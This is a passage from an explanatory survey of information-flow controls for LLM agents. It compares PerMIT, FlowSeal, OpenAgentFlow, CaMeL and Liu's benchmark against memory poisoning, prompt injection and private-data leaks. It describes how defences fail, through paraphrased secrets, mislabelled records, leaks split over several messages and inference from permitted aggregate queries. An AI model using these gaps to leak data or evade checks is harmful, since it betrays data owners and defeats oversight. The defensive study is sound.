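- If two runs differ only in their hidden text and the gate displays and decides the same things in both, the main model behaves identically in both. Hidden text can therefore influence the model only through the gate.

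The second property assumes that both runs use the same random choices. Both properties assume that the software labels sources correctly and displays values faithfully, and neither guarantees that an approval is wise.

An approval covers a value and a tool, but not the task, the time or the call's other arguments. Suppose Mara approves the text "Hartley Foods owes $48,000" for an email to her manager, Lena. The agent can later send the same text to Jon without asking again, because it is using the same email tool. The company needs a separate rule about recipients to prevent that.

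Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which text planted in the agent's memory in one session takes effect in a later one. Without a defence, up to 80% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and type of memory. With PerMIT, no attacks succeeded when a model checked each approval, and at most 10% succeeded even when the gate approved everything.

The benchmark also scores usefulness across seven kinds of memory task, and the score is zero if an agent fails any one kind completely. One existing defence, a strict policy on data flows, scored zero with every model and type of memory. PerMIT scored 86 to 96 out of 100 with a simulated user who always decided correctly, 79 to 90 when the agent's own model decided, and 50 to 80 with two small models.

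These systems all have trouble with tasks in which the model has to understand the hidden value:

| System | What it hides from the model | Evidence | Work that suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOHP | Private values on a phone, such as card numbers | Five checks on one app | Anything beyond the vault's operations, such as interpreting a private message |
| SlotGuard | Paths, names and credentials | No planted credential leaked in synthetic sessions | Tasks that depend on the hidden part of a name |
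| PerMIT | Outside content that nobody has approved | Machine-checked proofs and attack tests | Tasks whose next step depends on unapproved content |

If Mara asks which customers have a good excuse for paying late, the model has to read their notes. References can't protect the notes once the model has read them, so the system needs another way to control what the model writes.

### Labels that list permitted readers

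A system can attach a list of permitted readers to each document and apply it to anything built from that document. Let R(d) be the set of people who may read document d. If an agent builds an output o from documents d₁ to dₙ, the people who may receive it are:

R(o) = R(d₁) ∩ R(d₂) ∩ … ∩ R(dₙ)

Every recipient must be allowed to read every source. Suppose Mara's agent has read three documents:

| Document | Permitted readers |
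|---|---|
| Hartley Foods record | Mara, Lena |
| Jon's project notes | Mara, Jon |
| Price list | Mara, Jon, Lena |

These are the permitted recipients for different combinations:

| Sources of the email | Permitted recipients |
|---|---|
| Jon's notes and the price list | Mara, Jon |
| Hartley record and the price list | Mara, Lena |
| Hartley record and Jon's notes | Mara |

In the last case, neither Jon nor Lena may receive the email, although each may read one of its sources. Mara always stays on the list because her agent reads only data she may read.

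The rule also blocks harmless outputs. The sentence "60 of my customers are overdue" comes from 60 records that Jon may not read, so it can't go to him. If the company is willing to let analysts share such counts, an authorized person has to create an exception. Security researchers call this declassification.

### Flow control in agents since 2025

Security researchers have used labels of this kind since the 1970s, and in 2025 several systems adapted information-flow control to LLM agents. Prompt Flow Integrity, built by Kim and colleagues, splits an agent into two parts. The untrusted part has few permissions and reads outside data, while the trusted part receives identifiers instead of the text. The system runs further checks before outside data can affect a sensitive action.

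Kim and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tasks. None of the attacks succeeded. The share of tasks that agents completed while resisting attacks rose from 27.8% to 55.7%.

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) describes two other 2025 systems, CaMeL and FIDES, that applied the idea differently. CaMeL works out the plan from the user's request, so text the agent retrieves later can't change the plan. It also tags each value with limits on where it may go. FIDES labels data by confidentiality and trustworthiness, then applies fixed rules to these labels to allow or block actions.

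A fixed plan is poorly suited to tasks where the next step depends on what the agent finds. Jiang and colleagues cite AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark of such tasks, on which CaMeL scored zero for usefulness.

Later systems take more account of what happened earlier in a session. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records the interactions between agents, tools and databases as a graph. Its rules apply to whole paths through the graph, such as "from the customer table to an outside address", and can allow an action, block it or have the system ask the user.

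OpenAgentFlow, the system from Chen and colleagues, checks every action just before it takes effect. When the customer search returns an amount or phone number, the system records the value and its source. If the value later appears in an email, the system can recognise it, even if a different agent wrote the email. It traces the value using its own records, not an agent's account. It applies fixed rules to the clear cases and uses language models for the rest.

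Chen and colleagues tested OpenAgentFlow on 300 cases of their own and 1,220 from a public benchmark based on AgentDojo:

| Test | Harmful actions blocked | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Own cases | 164 of 172 (95.35%) | 10 of 128 (7.81%) |
| Public benchmark | 340 of 352 (96.59%) | 17 of 868 (1.96%) |

OpenAgentFlow uses a model for its hardest decisions. When that model judged every case in the public benchmark alone, it caught 98.58% of harmful actions, slightly more than OpenAgentFlow did, but it also blocked 11.41% of legitimate ones, nearly six times as many as OpenAgentFlow. On their own cases, Chen and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors involved disguised private values or harmless text that resembled them.

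### What FlowSeal blocks

Shim and colleagues built a system called FlowSeal to stop the three attacks that had worked on their personal assistant. It takes ownership labels from existing information, such as email senders and document access lists. FlowSeal then handles each tool call in this order:

1. When the agent reads something, FlowSeal checks whether the result contains private records and remembers which ones.
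2. When the agent writes or shares something, FlowSeal identifies the recipient. It allows messages to people the owner trusts and blocks those to people on the owner's blocklist.
3. For anyone else, it sends the private records and the proposed message to a separate language model, which answers only "safe" or "blocked".
4. If the answer is "blocked", the agent can ask the data's owner for permission.

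The separate model never receives the attacker's conversation, and the agent can't skip the check. In this table, the prompt defence is the one that told the model to get consent:

| Attack | Items leaked with the prompt defence | Items leaked with FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Joint work on a document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Correcting a list | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Request and answer in different channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

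Across all eight sets of attacks, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of items. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the list attack extracted 34.7% of items from an assistant with another defence and none from one with FlowSeal.

FlowSeal comes with a proof that private data can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless the separate model wrongly returns "safe". That exception is large because the decision still depends on a language model. Shim and colleagues left prompt injection out of their study, so the leakage figures apply only to attacks that mislead the model in other ways.

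Agents with FlowSeal completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks that required no private data, compared with 75.9% for the best of five prompt-based defences. The gap was much larger when agents should have shared private data. In a test where the owner would agree to share the data if asked, FlowSeal's agents delivered only 32.7% of the items, while agents with four of the other defences delivered 61% to 86%. FlowSeal's agents delivered less mainly because they asked for consent less often.

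### What per-call rules, session budgets and flow rules refuse

Liu's June 2026 benchmark, revised in November, compared several kinds of control by running the same prescribed tool calls on real MCP servers. Per-call rules checked whether the agent was allowed to use a given tool and destination. A session budget also limited what the agent could send after it had read something sensitive. Flow rules kept sensitive data behind a handle, and the system compared the data's label with the destination before moving it.

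| Action | Per-call rules | Session budget | Flow rules with handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a secret in a private file that may hold it | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Send an unrelated note after reading a secret | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Send a secret to a destination that may not have it | Leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send a secret that the agent already has as plain text | Leaked | Blocked | Leaked |
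| Save a secret with a missing or wrong label in a file that may not have it | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |
| Write to a file without permission | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The first two actions are legitimate, and the other four should fail. Per-call rules allowed the same kind of leak as Mara's email to Jon because the agent had permission both to read the data and to send data to the destination.

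The session budget stopped that leak by refusing almost everything the agent tried afterwards. Under such a budget, once Mara's agent had read a customer record, it couldn't email Jon to say that Mara was running late. The budget refused four of the six legitimate workflows that Liu tested. Liu chose these workflows to cover particular situations, so they don't measure how often a budget would interfere with ordinary work.

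Flow rules allowed all six, but they protected a secret only while it stayed behind its handle. In a related test, Liu used sealed reads, which never return the text of a classified document. These also prevented a user with a legitimate reason to read the document from seeing it.

None of the methods compared stopped a leak when a record was mislabeled, so a company that can't label its records accurately gains little from either a budget or flow rules.

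Per-call rules that are too strict can also block legitimate work. In a separate test with live models and no attacks, agents completed 68 of 69 tasks without controls, but 60 of 68 and 59 of 67 under two systems with per-call rules. Liu had based the rules on one reference solution per task, which left little room for other solutions.

Liu wrote both of those systems. They gave identical results on the MCP servers when they had the same handle features, which suggests that a company can add flow rules to an existing gateway without adopting a new kind of runtime. In Liu's timing test, the slower system added about 0.3 milliseconds to copying a file.

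### Paraphrase and label creep

A system that looks for recorded values can recognise "$48,000" in an email but would probably miss "our bakery client is nearly fifty thousand behind", which discloses the same debt. FlowSeal uses a language model to catch such rewording, but Shim and colleagues found that paraphrase was still its main weakness. The model also sometimes blocked messages that mentioned a private record by name without revealing its contents.

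A fact can also leak in pieces. One message might give the customer's name, another the size of the debt, and a third how late the payment is. Each could pass a check that examines messages one at a time.

The system could instead assume that everything the model writes comes from everything in its context. Kim and colleagues give a reason for this caution, which is that any part of the context may influence the output, and measuring how much usually requires access to the model's internals. With this assumption, rewording no longer matters because the label doesn't depend on the words. But the list of permitted recipients shrinks as the agent reads more, a problem called label creep:

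| Time | The agent reads | Who may receive its next message |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Price list | Mara, Jon, Lena |
| 9:10 | Jon's notes | Mara, Jon |
| 9:20 | Hartley Foods record | Mara |

At 9:30, Mara asks the agent to tell Lena that a meeting has moved. The system blocks the message, even though the meeting is unrelated to any of the documents.

Starting each task with an empty context would restore the full list, but the agent would lose what it had learned. Keeping sensitive values behind references also helps, because a value that never enters the context doesn't restrict later messages. Other systems estimate which sources influenced an output and ignore the rest, so an error in the estimate can cause a leak.

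### Who can approve a disclosure

When a system blocks a message, a person deciding whether to release it needs to know the exact text, the recipient, the source of the data and the reason for sending it. A prompt like "Allow the agent to email Jon?" leaves out most of this. AOHP is designed to explain where the data comes from, where it is going, why, and what will happen next.

The person also needs the authority to share the data. Permission to read the Hartley Foods record doesn't entitle Mara to pass it on, just as Saltzer and Schroeder's tax adviser couldn't disclose a client's income. FlowSeal sends its requests to the data's owner. In Mara's company, that might be Lena or whoever is responsible for customer data.

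The study of user-written permission rules suggests that too many approval requests can make approval meaningless. FlowSeal therefore asks the owner to approve a message only after its other checks have failed to clear it.

Requiring permission also causes problems when owners don't answer. Shim and colleagues tried blocking every message to an unfamiliar recipient until the owner gave permission. The simulated owners ignored all the requests, and the agents completed none of their ordinary tasks.

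PerMIT can use a language model as the approver, which saves people's time but brings back the risk of misjudgement. Jiang and colleagues have not yet measured how much effort approving requests would take real users. Liu points out that a valid approval record proves only that the system received a "yes" for that request, not that anyone read it.

### Disclosure over many permitted queries

Private data can also leak through answers that the recipient is entitled to have. Suppose every analyst may request totals for the whole company but not other analysts' customer records. Jon asks for two totals:

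| Query | Overdue debt |
|---|---|
| All customers | $2,310,000 |
| All customers outside Ripon | $2,262,000 |

Hartley Foods is the only customer in Ripon, so the $48,000 difference is its debt. Reader labels don't prevent this inference, because the company has declassified totals for all analysts.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a similar example with tax records in *Data Agents Under Attack*. They add that an agent can itself break one broad question into many permitted queries and combine the answers. They tested six data-analysis agents, including two commercial cloud services, and found this weakness in at least three.

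Wang and colleagues name three controls that such systems lack. One is a minimum group size, which blocks totals that cover too few records. It would block Jon's request for the total for Ripon alone, but not his requests for the two totals in the table, because each covers thousands of customers. To block those, the system would also have to compare each new query with earlier ones.

A query budget limits how many questions a person may ask. It slows this kind of reconstruction, but Jon needed only two queries. The budget also has to cover all his sessions and agents, and a database can't enforce that if the agents use a shared account.

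Differential privacy adds random noise to each answer, so that one customer's data has little effect on what anyone can learn. Suppose each total has a typical error of $100,000, about 4% of the true figure. Subtracting one total from the other combines their errors:

√(100,000² + 100,000²) ≈ $141,000

An estimate of $48,000 with an error of $141,000 reveals very little about Hartley Foods, while each total is still accurate enough for most purposes. But if Jon could repeat both queries 100 times with new noise each time, averaging the results would reduce the error to about $14,000. The system therefore has to limit the total information it releases as well as add noise to each answer. Limiting each person separately isn't enough if colleagues can compare results, because two of them can learn more together than either could alone.
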